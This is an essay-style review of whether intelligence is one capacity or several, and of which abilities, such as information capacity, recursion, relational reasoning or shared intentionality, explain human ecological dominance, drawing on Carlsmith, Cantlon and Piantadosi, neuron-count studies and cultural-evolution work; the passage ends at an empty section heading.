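# Intelligence as a cluster of abilities, and which of them explain human dominance

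## The nine abilities, human dominance, and what it means to explain one by the other

Human intelligence is the usual explanation for human dominance over other species. People live in deserts, tundra and rainforest, they farm or graze much of the land, and the survival of many other animals now depends on what people decide to do. No other animal has comparable range and influence. Most of the biologists, psychologists and anthropologists who write about this dominance agree that something about the human mind is responsible, but they disagree about what. "Intelligence" covers many abilities, including memory, reasoning, communication and learning from others, and other animals have most of these to some degree. This raises the questions of whether these are separate abilities or expressions of one general capacity, and whether any one of them explains human dominance by itself.

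### Carlsmith's list

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that humans exert more intentional control over their environment than any other species ever has, and gives Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as examples. He suggests that humans can do this largely because their minds do nine things in ways no other species can match: planning, learning, communication, deduction, memory, explanation, imagination, experimentation and cooperation. He calls this loose cluster "intelligence" and adds that "very little will rest on the term".

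Carlsmith gives no argument that the nine abilities are distinct, and some plainly overlap. For example, explaining something to a child is also communicating, and it is hard to see how anyone could experiment without remembering earlier results. Cooperation is an odd member of the list, since it depends on motives, such as tolerance of strangers, as much as on thinking. The list is not a theory of the mind, but Carlsmith's purpose requires only that some agent could be better than humans at things of this sort. By "more intelligent" he means better at the listed abilities, and he sets aside broader notions such as being good at "achieving objectives". This restriction matters a great deal here because, on the broader notion, saying that humans control their surroundings because they are intelligent would come close to saying that they get what they want because they are good at getting it.

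One objection is that nobody can place nine different abilities on one scale. Carlsmith replies that houses also differ in many respects, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. This reply works when one option is better on nearly every count, because the ranking is then the same however a buyer weighs floor space against plumbing. It would not help with a choice between a small flat near work and a large house two hours away. If humans outdo chimpanzees at all nine abilities, we can rank the two species without weighting the abilities; if chimpanzees match humans at one or two, we need a few weights. Either way, we would still have to work out which abilities explain human dominance, which is harder than ranking the species.

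### The argument from dominance, and two doubts

Carlsmith introduces the list partly to examine an argument made by Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Stuart Russell (who calls it the "gorilla problem") and Richard Ngo (the "second species argument"), among others. They argue that the fate of chimpanzees is now in human hands mainly because of a difference in intelligence rather than, say, physical strength. They conclude that chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans, and that humans should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves.

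Carlsmith finds the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because of how it compares species. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence is not enough by itself to give one species control over another. A defender could reply that humans may have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, that the human lead over chimpanzees may be far larger than the chimpanzee lead over mice, or that humans may lead in some particular ability at which chimpanzees and mice are about equally poor. Any of these replies would rescue the argument, but only by replacing the simple idea that more intelligence brings more control with a more specific claim that needs its own evidence.

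The other doubt is about culture. Carlsmith writes that human control over other species has limits, and that one can debate whether intelligence is the best explanation of the control we do have, even allowing for accumulating culture and technology. A single human, without help or education, would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The actors that have really changed the planet are groups with technology, such as countries and companies. This doubt is more basic than the point about mice, because it implies that the individual mind may be the wrong place to look for an explanation. But the two explanations overlap, since learning, communication and cooperation are on Carlsmith's list of abilities, and culture could not accumulate without them.

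(Carlsmith thinks a further objection more important than either: chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while humans will have some control over the AI systems they build. That is a point about AI, and it leaves the comparison of species where it was.)

### Measures of dominance

It helps to define human dominance before asking what explains it. Several measures are in use, and humans do not come first on all of them.

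Humans have a larger geographic range than any other mammal. The anthropologist Charles Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 mammal species. Humans occupy as much land as all other mammals combined, according to Scientific American's report on the work, *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. The grey wolf comes next, with half as much. Perreault used the relationship between a lineage's range and its age, number of species and variety of body sizes to estimate that a typical mammal lineage would need 88 million years and about 2,200 separate species to spread as far by genetic evolution. Humans did it as a single species in under 300,000 years.

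Perreault attributes the difference to culture. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and took no part in the work, agrees that culture was probably a key factor, but told Scientific American that the cause could instead be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some combination. Mesoudi's caution seems right, because the calculation measures the gap between humans and an ordinary mammal without identifying its cause, and "culture" is a name for whatever that cause was. Perreault also notes that the range belongs to the species, not to any one person or group. Hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari, for example, might not survive long in Greenland.

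Humans look less dominant when measured by biomass, the total living weight of a species. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. Cattle alone make up 38%, more than humans, but their numbers reflect human decisions. Biomass is therefore a guide to dominance only for someone who already knows which species keeps the other. Humans are also a tiny share of life as a whole. They weigh about 400 million tonnes, about a sixth of which is carbon, while bacteria contain an estimated 70 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly a thousand times as much as humans do.

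The change over time is more informative than the present totals. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute's summary of the study. Nobody supposes that people became five times better at planning or deduction in those 170 years. A change in inborn ability therefore did not drive this part of the rise, though inborn ability may well have been a condition of it.

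A related measure multiplies weight by distance travelled. One recent paper states its result in its title, *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*. By this measure, the yearly migration of more than a million wildebeest, gazelles and zebras in the Serengeti involves about as much movement as the travel to a single Hajj or football World Cup.

Land use is another candidate, but it shows how much people affect the environment, which is not the same as controlling it. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, reports that people have altered 70% of the land surface that plants could occupy and have cut the mass of land vegetation by about half since farming began some 11,000 years ago. Livestock production alone takes up more than a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. But cyanobacteria, which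 controlled nothing, arguably changed the environment more than people have, because they filled the atmosphere with oxygen and so made all later air-breathing life possible.

That is why Carlsmith speaks of *intentional* control. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms modify their surroundings in their own favour, as beavers do when they dam a stream, and *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* describes humans as having grown from a primate omnivore into a niche constructor on the scale of the planet. Deliberate control is closest to what most people mean by human dominance, but it is also the measure with no agreed unit, and it leaves out a good deal of human influence. If early hunters wiped out the mammoths and mastodons, as *Destructive by nature?* assumes for the sake of its argument, then humans have been "hyper-dominant" members of their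 ecological communities for at least 50,000 years, since long before farming. Those hunters probably did not intend to exterminate the mammoths.

Humans do worst when success is measured by persistence, meaning how long a lineage lasts. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that people judge success by things that general intelligence happens to be good at, such as technology and control of the environment, and then conclude that general intelligence is the key to success. To avoid this circularity, he proposes persistence, which applies to every organism. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Lineages with nothing like general intelligence have lasted far longer. Sharks have been around for over 400 million years, horseshoe crabs for over 450 million (about 1,500 times as long as humans), and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion.

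The charge of circularity is a good one, but the comparison is uneven. Klotz compares a single species with sharks and cyanobacteria, which are whole branches of the tree of life, each with a great many species that have appeared and gone extinct. Any young species does badly on this measure, whether or not it is intelligent. A fairer comparison would be between sharks and mammals, the branch to which humans belong, and mammals survived the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago.

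Klotz's better argument is about the future. Humans are the only species to have produced threats to its own existence, such as nuclear weapons, and they did so in very little time. *An Unstoppable Species?* counters that the worldwide spread of humans gives them an "extinction immunity" that no other creature larger than a microbe has had, since survivors elsewhere could repopulate a lost continent. The two claims are about different disasters, because spread protects a species against a catastrophe on one continent but much less against one that people bring about everywhere at once.

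Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant. He disputes that this shows general intelligence to be a good long-term strategy, but one can agree with him and still ask where human dominance came from. The dominance that needs explaining is the unequalled scale on which humans occupy, use and deliberately change their environment, including the fate of other species. It includes range, land use, deliberate control and, with the qualification about cattle, biomass. Persistence is a separate matter.

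### Four senses of "explain"

Suppose someone says that language explains human dominance. This could mean at least four things.

- **Language is necessary.** Without it, humans would not dominate. This is a weak claim, because a great many things are necessary in this sense, including hands.
- **Language is sufficient.** Give apes language, leave the rest of their minds as they are, and dominance follows. This is a very strong claim.
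- **Language adds a fixed share.** It brings a certain amount of extra control, and the same amount whatever else the animal can do.
- **Language multiplies the effect of other abilities.** What it is worth then depends on how much planning, memory and so on there is for it to work with.

People easily confuse different senses of "explain", most often by treating an ability that is necessary for human dominance as if it explained dominance in a stronger sense. An ability explains dominance *separately* only if a difference in that ability would produce some stated part of dominance even if the other abilities stayed at the level of other apes. Showing that the ability is necessary does not establish this.

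The multiplying case causes the most trouble, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose a species' output is the amount of control it has, and this equals A times C. A might be the problem-solving ability of individuals and C the stock of knowledge they learn from others, but any two causes would do. Apes have A = 1 and C = 1, while humans have A = 4 and C = 5.

| | C = 1 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1 (apes) | 5 |
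| A = 4 | 4 | 20 (humans) |

Output rises from 1 to 20, a gain of 19. Raising A alone takes output from 1 to 4, a gain of 3, and raising C alone takes it from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. Together those make 7, and the other 12 comes only from raising both. A's share of the total gain therefore depends on the order. A adds 3 of the 19 (16%) if it rises first, but 15 (79%) if C rises first.

One option is to average over the two orders, which credits A with 9 and C with 10. Economists often do this to divide inequality among its causes, for example. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint surplus among players. When two inputs multiply each other, the rule gives each of them half of the joint part, which here is 6 of the 12. The shares add up to the whole,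 the order of the inputs makes no difference, and an input that does nothing gets nothing. These properties make the rule attractive as bookkeeping, but someone who preferred to credit each cause in the order in which it really changed would not be making a mistake about apes or humans. With nine abilities instead of two, the method would also require the output for all 512 combinations of ape-level and human-level abilities, very few of which occur in nature.

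The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that when causes interact, it is impossible even in concept to assign each of them a quantity of the result (*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). When two bricklayers both lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of what he contributed. But if one only mixes mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't tell us how much of the wall each man built. We can divide up the result only when effects add, so that a change in one cause makes the same difference whatever the level of the other. Lewontin was writing about genes and environments, and he complained that people assume additivity far more often than they show it. The same complaint applies to most claims that one ability is "mainly" responsible for human success.

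Some questions about A and C still have definite answers that don't depend on a convention. In the example, A alone would add 3 for an ape, a human who lost the advantage in A would lose 15, and a human who lost the advantage in C would lose 16. The two losses add up to 31, more than the whole gain, which is a sign that they are not shares of a total. Different kinds of evidence bear on these numbers. An animal that excels at one ability and lacks the others is evidence about the 3, or about the 4 that C alone would add. People cut off from their culture, such as explorers lost in unfamiliar country, are evidence about the 16. A researcher who studies such animals may therefore find an ability nearly useless while a colleague who studies such people finds it indispensable, and both may be right.

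The contrast is sharper if apes have none of one ingredient. Suppose C = 0 for apes and everything else stays the same. Raising A from 1 to 4 in apes then adds nothing, since four times zero is zero, so A explains none of the difference by itself. Yet humans with A = 1 would have an output of 5 instead of 20, a loss of three quarters.

### The basic terms and the four views

Lewontin's second complaint bears on how psychologists measure intelligence. Researchers cannot say how much of a person's height is due to genes, so they ask instead how much of the *variation* in height goes with variation in genes. The answer to this different question holds only for the population they studied. Northcott, who took up the critique over thirty years later, also concludes that the technique is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes. In the example above, suppose a group of people all have C =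 5 and differ only in A. Every difference in their output would come from A, so someone who studied only this group would conclude that C did not matter, although without C their output would fall by four fifths.

Most research on human intelligence compares people with people. Its central finding is the *positive manifold*, the tendency of individuals who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The single statistical factor that summarises this tendency among the members of one species is called *g*. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) recounts that Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in 1904, that Louis Thurstone responded in 1938 with seven "primary mental abilities", and that later psychologists combined both in a hierarchy. The paper also remarks that this literature, for all its insights, has little to offer on what makes human intelligence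 special. That should not be surprising, since the research set out to measure differences among people.

A capacity is *domain-general* if an animal can use it on many kinds of problem, social or physical, familiar or new. It is *domain-specific* if it works on only one kind, as may be true of a bird's memory for where it has hidden food. These terms describe how a mind works, while *g* describes how individuals differ, and one does not automatically imply the other.

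In *social learning*, an animal learns by watching others, interacting with them or using what they have made. *Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that have improved over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. People can use such a technique without understanding why it works. The website Becoming Human stresses this point, explaining that useful practices can build up in a population without anyone designing them.

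There are four main views of how humans came to dominate. One is that humans have more of a single general capacity that other apes share, and that this explains their lead in all nine abilities. Another is that one special ability, such as language, made an otherwise ape-like mind far more powerful. A third is that many abilities improved together and reinforced one another, so most of the gain came from the combination. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich defend the fourth view in *The cultural niche*. They argue that humans may be smarter than other animals but owe their success to accumulated culture, because no individual is nearly smart enough to work out alone how to survive in even a single habitat.

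## The view that humans have more of one general capacity

Humans outdo other apes at nearly everything on Carlsmith's list, and the simplest explanation would be that a single difference accounts for all of these advantages. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) give the fullest recent defence of this idea in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that human minds work much like ape minds but can handle far more information.

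They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. Passing information matters as much as storing it, because an animal that gets better at sensing what others want gains little if that information never reaches the systems for learning and memory. They propose a genetic change that affects the whole mind. They don't claim to explain why one person scores higher than another on a test, so their concept of capacity is not *g*.

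### The case against a special ability

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue against "silver bullet" theories, which hold that one specialised adaptation, such as grammar or an understanding of other minds, set humans apart. They point out that people have to learn language, mathematics and toolmaking, and that the youngest children lack what adults know in these areas. These skills also differ greatly, and an inborn gift for grammar would not obviously help someone make a spear. Finally, researchers tend to nominate the ability they study themselves, and these abilities cannot all be the one that set humans apart.

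That last point is weak, since disagreement among rival explanations does not show that all of them are wrong. The point about grammar and spears depends on whether an ability such as language can improve other kinds of thinking, and those who favor the language explanation believe it can.

A better argument is that tests of special abilities also test general ones. A grammar test also requires memory, attention and learning, so if apes are worse at those, we learn little about their grammar when they fail it. Cantlon and Piantadosi therefore look at tasks with arbitrary objects, where no specialised ability should help. In one task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% correct and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 203 trials,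 and six-year-olds 96. When learning to tell sequences apart, people reached 90% in 30 trials and macaques in 400. Memories also fade about three times faster in monkeys than in people, and three times faster again in pigeons.

These differences are large, but they don't reflect inborn capacity alone. Children arrive at the experiment knowing words like "same" and "different", and they have had years of practice working out what adults want. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute part of the gap to instruction.

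If humans only have more of a general capacity than other animals, other animals should have some success at supposedly human skills and should fail as tasks demand more of that capacity. Several results fit this prediction. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one-step and two-step solutions to a puzzle box, but only children copied a three-step solution. In another project, researchers trained a child and a bonobo from three months of age to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand speech. The bonobo could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", so it was using word order. It had trouble with "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has hardly more difficult grammar but one more thing to remember.

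Children provide another comparison, because their capacity grows with age. Mental addition, mental rotation, memory search and simple movements all speed up along a similar curve during childhood, which suggests a shared limit. Children also become able to relate more things at once. They can relate two or three things much earlier than the four in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar". Among children aged three to five, the capacity to relate several things accounted for 80% of the age-related variation in understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many other things, such as vocabulary, also improve between three and five, and any of them could account for a good part of an age-related difference.

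### How a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind

If people only have more of what apes have, it is puzzling that they do things apes don't do at all, such as algebra. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon answers that Darwin was right to see a difference of degree, but that "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind".

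The argument is that some rules have a minimum size. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the same example as Cantlon and Piantadosi, the sequence ABAB, where the rule is "repeat the pair".

1. After AB, the learner has seen one pair and no repetition.
2. After ABA, the first item has come back, but the next could be anything. The sequence might turn out to be ABAB, ABAC or ABAA.
3. Only the fourth item completes the second pair, so only a learner who holds all four can compare one pair with the other.

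An animal that can hold only three items in mind never has both pairs in mind together. More training only gives it more three-item fragments, none of which contains the repeated pair. It can memorise these fragments, but it cannot find the rule and apply it to CDCD. A small increase in memory, from three items to four, makes it possible for the animal to find the rule.

The example is a little too simple, because an animal could recognize ABAB by noticing that each item matches the one two places back, which requires holding only three items at a time. This shortcut does not work for ABBA. Suppose an animal retains only the last three items it saw and has to tell ABBA from ABBC, with new symbols on every trial. Both sequences start with ABB, so they differ only in whether the last item matches the first. By the time the animal sees the last item, it has lost the first and retains only BBA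 or BBC. Since the symbols are always new, each of these is just a repeated item followed by a different one. Someone who already knew the rule could deliberately remember the first item, but a learner who has not yet found the rule has no reason to.

Nested sentences have the same structure as ABBA. In "The senator the chef attacked laughed", the senator comes first, then the chef, then the chef's verb and finally the senator's. A listener who has forgotten the senator by the end cannot say who laughed. Cantlon and Piantadosi give an example with one more layer, "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". People struggle with this sentence even though it follows the same rule, so human capacity also has a limit, though a higher one.

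Plans can be nested as well. Someone who wants to dig up a root may need to sharpen a stick, and may first need to strike a flake from a stone to use as a blade. While striking the stone, they have to remember two unfinished jobs in the right order. Animals in the wild rarely use one tool to make another.

Cantlon and Piantadosi tested the general point with a computer model that searches for the shortest program able to produce a given sequence. A sequence has a pattern to find only if that program is shorter than the sequence itself. Otherwise, the learner might as well memorise the sequence. The model could detect patterns only once it had memory for more than about four or five items. That number depends on the operations the modellers built in, such as "repeat" and "reverse".

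They also cite theorems from computer science. If a computer's memory grows too slowly as its inputs get longer, it can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, which excludes unlimited nesting. More memory enlarges the range of problems it can solve, whereas many changes of design, such as adding a second memory tape, do not. The theorems are a good analogy but don't apply directly to brains, because they concern inputs of ever-increasing length and every brain has a fixed size. Strictly speaking, a human brain, like a chimpanzee's, can recognise only the simplest class of patterns.

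Neural networks are a closer parallel, because large ones have gained abilities that smaller ones of similar design lacked. But their performance also depends on the amount of training data, so someone who credits human success to accumulated knowledge could cite them too.

Apes and monkeys are harder to place. Baboons do better than chance at repeating sequences of four locations, while people manage six. After a year of practice at touching briefly flashed numerals in order, chimpanzees did about as well as people with five numerals. With six, they were right 65% of the time, against 80% for people. Macaques learned to treat sequences of symbols as nested after extra training, and crows did at least as well on the same task. These results support the claim that other animals have some of each supposedly human ability, but not the claim that there is a barrier at four items that no training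 can overcome. Either the barrier that matters is higher, or the species differ mostly in how fast they learn, in which case the ABAB argument explains less of the gap than it seems to.

### Brain size and neuron counts

A human brain weighs about 1,460 grams, roughly three times as much as a chimpanzee's. Most regions of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are larger in humans than in other primates. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that a simple change in the timing of development could have enlarged almost the whole brain at once. The number of neurons an animal has depends on how many precursor cells the embryo starts with and how long it goes on producing neurons from them, and human embryos go on for longer than those of other primates. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest while making up about 2% of its weight. It must have given humans some advantage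 that made up for this energy use, but we can't infer from the energy use what that advantage was.

Size cannot be the whole story, because elephants and many whales have larger brains than people do. The usual reply comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who argues that what matters is the number of neurons in the cortex. In most mammals, neurons become more thinly spread as the cortex gets larger. In primates this happens much less, as the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* also reports, so a large primate brain has far more neurons than another mammal's brain of the same weight. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, a study on which Herculano-Houzel also worked, give these figures:

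| Species | Brain weight (grams) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

A giraffe's brain weighs more than seven times as much as a rhesus monkey's but has about the same number of cortical neurons. An elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, according to the Darwinian Conservatism blog post *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage" in the Cerebral Cortex?* (2026). But 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which Herculano-Houzel and colleagues have linked to control of the trunk.

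The whale figures depend heavily on the counting method. An earlier team, Eriksen and Pakkenberg, had put the minke whale's cortex at 12.8 billion neurons, four times the new figure. They counted cells in small frames on thin slices, using 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and at most 215 neurons per brain. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues instead cut the cortex of half a brain into 148 blocks, turned each block into an even suspension of cell nuclei, and counted samples from it. Neurons are sparse and unevenly spread in a whale's cortex, so counts from a few tiny frames can easily be wrong, and mixing the nuclei evenly avoids this problem. The two teams roughly agreed on the number of other cells, which are far more numerous, and this supports the explanation, though the new figure comes from only half of one whale's brain.

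Toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins, matter more here than the minke, a filter feeder, because they include the species with the highest counts. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) reports an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons in ten long-finned pilot whales, measured by the slice method. This is almost twice the human number by the same method. Another team reported 43.1 billion for the killer whale. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues predict only 4.7 billion for that species, but they used a formula fitted to other species and have not counted the neurons in a killer whale.

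One count with the newer method goes against them. Avelino-de-Souza's own 2018 thesis reported 11.8 billion cortical neurons in the short-finned pilot whale, where the formula predicts 3.0 billion. Herculano-Houzel told the blog Darwinian Conservatism that the specimen had been in preservative for a very long time, so nobody could be sure what share of the nuclei belonged to neurons, and that a better specimen, from a beluga, was waiting to be counted. Until someone counts the neurons in that brain, the reply works for elephants and probably for minke whales, but remains a prediction for toothed whales.

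The human figure is uncertain too. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) shows that the familiar total of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four men, and that the data support only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A study of five women by the same method suggests 61 to 73 billion. For the cortex alone, three studies described in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion, with individual counts from 7.2 to 32 billion. The lowest count is below the 8 to 9 billion estimated for gorillas and orangutans, but nobody would infer that the person was only as intelligent as a gorilla. Either the counts are inaccurate or the number of neurons is only a rough guide to what a brain can do.

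Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, favour the second explanation. They had once cited the high whale counts as evidence that more neurons do not necessarily bring more intelligence, but withdrew that argument after the minke result. They still regard neuron counts as noisy predictors of cognition. Among primates, body size accounts for about 90% of the variation in neuron number, and humans have about as many neurons as their size predicts. I would not make too much of this last point, because the difference at issue is only about a factor of two, which looks small on the logarithmic scale used for the comparison. Gorillas are heavier than people and have about half as many cortical neurons.

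The counts are also a problem for Cantlon and Piantadosi, who identify the human change with greater density of neurons. By the table's figures, humans have about 11 million cortical neurons per gram of brain, and chimpanzees have 13 to 16 million. Humans have more neurons because they have a larger brain of the primate type, and the neurons are, if anything, less densely packed. Cantlon and Piantadosi can keep their theory by appealing to the number of neurons instead of density. But they also use density to explain why crows, whose brains are small, do as well as monkeys on many tasks.

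### Predictions, and whether "capacity" is too elastic

If humans simply have more capacity, they should do better in every domain, social and physical, and their lead should grow as tasks require them to hold more in mind and combine more. Giving children and apes the same mixed set of problems tests the first prediction. The results from the puzzle boxes and the bonobo's sentences fit the second, but those from the odd-one-out task fit it less well. The three objects in that task are in full view, so there is little to hold in mind, yet young children learned about ten times faster than chimpanzees.

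Cooperation is the hardest of the nine abilities for this view to explain, because it depends on motives. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that apes do not learn as children do even when people give them plenty of social contact, so a more sociable upbringing is not enough. That is fair, but it does not show that more capacity would be enough without the motives. They think capacity led to human dominance indirectly, by starting a cycle in which better learners built up more culture, which then made still better learning more useful. If so, capacity might explain the human lead in most of the nine abilities but not explain dominance on its own.

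More generally, "capacity" may be defined too loosely for the view to be refuted. It can mean the number of items held, how long they are held, the speed of learning, self-control or the density of neurons. Cantlon and Piantadosi write at one point that evolution doubled human capacity, and at another cite an estimate that humans have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons. They suggest that children can handle rules across four items between the ages of three and five, but also cite a timetable in which children first handle relations among four things at age eleven. A supporter of the view can therefore usually find some sense in which the more successful species had more capacity.

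They accept that capacity is hard to measure directly, and they propose several methods. The most promising is to have different species predict the next symbol in an unfamiliar sequence, such as one that repeats "abbac", and to calculate from their accuracy how much of the pattern they have learned. Motivation complicates the comparison, because a bored animal can score as poorly as one with less capacity. Recoding is another complication. A person who thinks of "abba" as a single word has one item to remember instead of four, so a test meant to measure raw capacity may partly measure language.

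To answer the objection, researchers would have to choose one such measure in advance and work out separately how much load a social or tool-using task carries. They could then predict each species' score on that task from its capacity alone. If humans still did much better than predicted at, say, learning from a demonstration, capacity would not be the whole explanation. Researchers could also change the load directly. Adults who have to remember something else while solving analogies shift from matching relations to matching objects, much as young children do. With apes, researchers could instead lighten the load, for instance by leaving every step of a problem in view, and see whether the gap between apes and people narrows by as much as the measure predicts.

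## The view that one special ability made the difference

Many researchers doubt that a human mind is only a roomier ape mind. They think our ancestors acquired one new ability, and that most of what people now do better than apes followed from it. At least six abilities have serious defenders. The theories differ a good deal, but for any of these abilities to explain the human lead by itself, three premises would have to be true:

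1. Humans have the ability and other animals lack it.
2. The other human advantages depend on it.
3. It came before them.

Hardly anyone defends all three at full strength, and some of the theorists say outright that their favoured ability is not enough by itself.

### Recursion and abstract relations

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed the best-known candidate, recursion, in *The Faculty of Language* (2002). In their account, the broad language faculty includes the systems people use to hear and produce speech, and the concepts and intentions they express with it. The narrow faculty is only the computation that connects sounds or signs with meanings, and they suggest that it consists of little besides recursion. Recursion builds an unlimited number of expressions from a limited stock of parts, because a finished expression can become part of a larger one. Anyone can put "Mary thinks that"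 in front of any sentence, so no sentence is the longest. Counting works similarly, because every whole number has a successor. Children grasp this at about three and a half, after learning the first few numbers one at a time, whereas chimpanzees in training took as long to learn each new numeral as the one before.

This theory is only about language, and it claims less than its reputation suggests. Hauser and colleagues hold that other animals share most or all of the broad faculty of language, but they also write that the human talent for vocal imitation may have evolved after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Words may be new too, since people can attach a word to almost any concept, while an animal's call is tied to a particular event, such as the arrival of a predator. Pinker and Jackendoff, who criticised the theory, expect most parts of language to combine shared and uniquely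 human features. If they are right, recursion is not the only new part of language, though it could still be the most important.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that the difference lies in reasoning about relations, an ability they consider more basic than language. They accept that many animals represent relations they can perceive. A baboon may know, for example, that a certain infant stays close to a certain female. On this account, only humans can treat "mother of" as a role that anyone might fill and reason about how that relation connects with others, for example that a grandmother is a parent's mother. Penn and colleagues call this *relational reinterpretation*. It also lets preschool children see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

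Several other abilities seem to need it. Grammar does, because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same people and the same relation and differ only in who fills which role. Explaining things by hidden causes does too. Nobody can see a belief or a gravitational force, so a person who infers one has to notice what different-looking events have in common. Penn and colleagues think it unlikely that such a skill evolved separately for each purpose, and propose one shared system that language, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds all use. But they describe it as "necessary – but not sufficient" for these abilities, each of which also has its own specialisations.

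They also deny that a larger brain alone produced this ability. Their evidence is a computer model called LISA, which reasons by analogy. LISA has to keep each role separate from whoever fills it while temporarily tying the two together, and the modellers found this hard to do in a neural network. Their inference was reasonable in 2008, but it looks much weaker now. In 2023 Holyoak himself, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, reported that the language model GPT-3 solved many analogy problems as well as people did, though nobody had built any such mechanism into it. GPT-3's training on human writing may explain much of its success, but the result does show that engineers' difficulty in building an ability by hand is poor evidence that a large network can't learn it.

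### Imagined scenarios and shared intentions

Thomas Suddendorf, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, considers imagination the main ability. In *The Gap* (2013), he argues that people can build nested scenarios, meaning they can imagine situations, combine them into larger ones and reflect on the result. This lets them prepare for next winter, or guess what another person will do by imagining being in that person's position. His theory also requires a second new trait, the urge to link our minds with those of others, which is a motive rather than an ability. People who tell each other their scenarios can correct a bad plan before anyone tries it, and can learn from events they never witnessed.

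Motives are also central to Tomasello's account in *Human Culture in Evolutionary Perspective*. He argues that humans have special skills and motivations for *shared intentionality*, which means forming joint goals and sharing experience by attending to things together, informing one another and teaching. A chimpanzee that watches another use a tool gathers information much as it might from the inanimate world, and the tool user may not know it is being watched. Human adults teach on purpose, and children conform as well as learn. Teaching and conformity keep a practice stable, which allows the next generation to improve it. Tomasello's theory easily explains cooperation, the ability that the capacity view had the most trouble explaining. Among the Ache, foragers in South America, people spend between 10% and 50% of their foraging time helping others, for example by carrying another person's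 child or cutting a trail for those behind.

With Esther Herrmann and others, Tomasello turned this into the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*. It holds that humans evolved a special set of social skills for taking part in a culture, and that they owe many of their other skills to that participation. Seed and Tomasello (2010), in *Primate Cognition*, describe how social skills could improve thinking about physical things:

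1. A child who talks and plays with others has to keep track of how they see the same situation.
2. The child learns to make such shifts of perspective alone, and so can think of one thing in several ways. A stick can be firewood, a lever or a pretend horse.
3. Symbols become possible, since a word picks out one way of looking at a thing.
4. With symbols and a willingness to learn from others, the child picks up tool use, ideas about causes, and eventually mathematics.

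The hypothesis implies that young children should surpass apes on social problems before they do on physical ones, which Herrmann and colleagues tested in 2007. Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy made a bolder prediction in an earlier paper, which Penn and colleagues quote. They wrote that if a child survived alone on a desert island until adulthood, an experiment nobody can run, its cognitive skills "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes.

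### Sequences and mental programs

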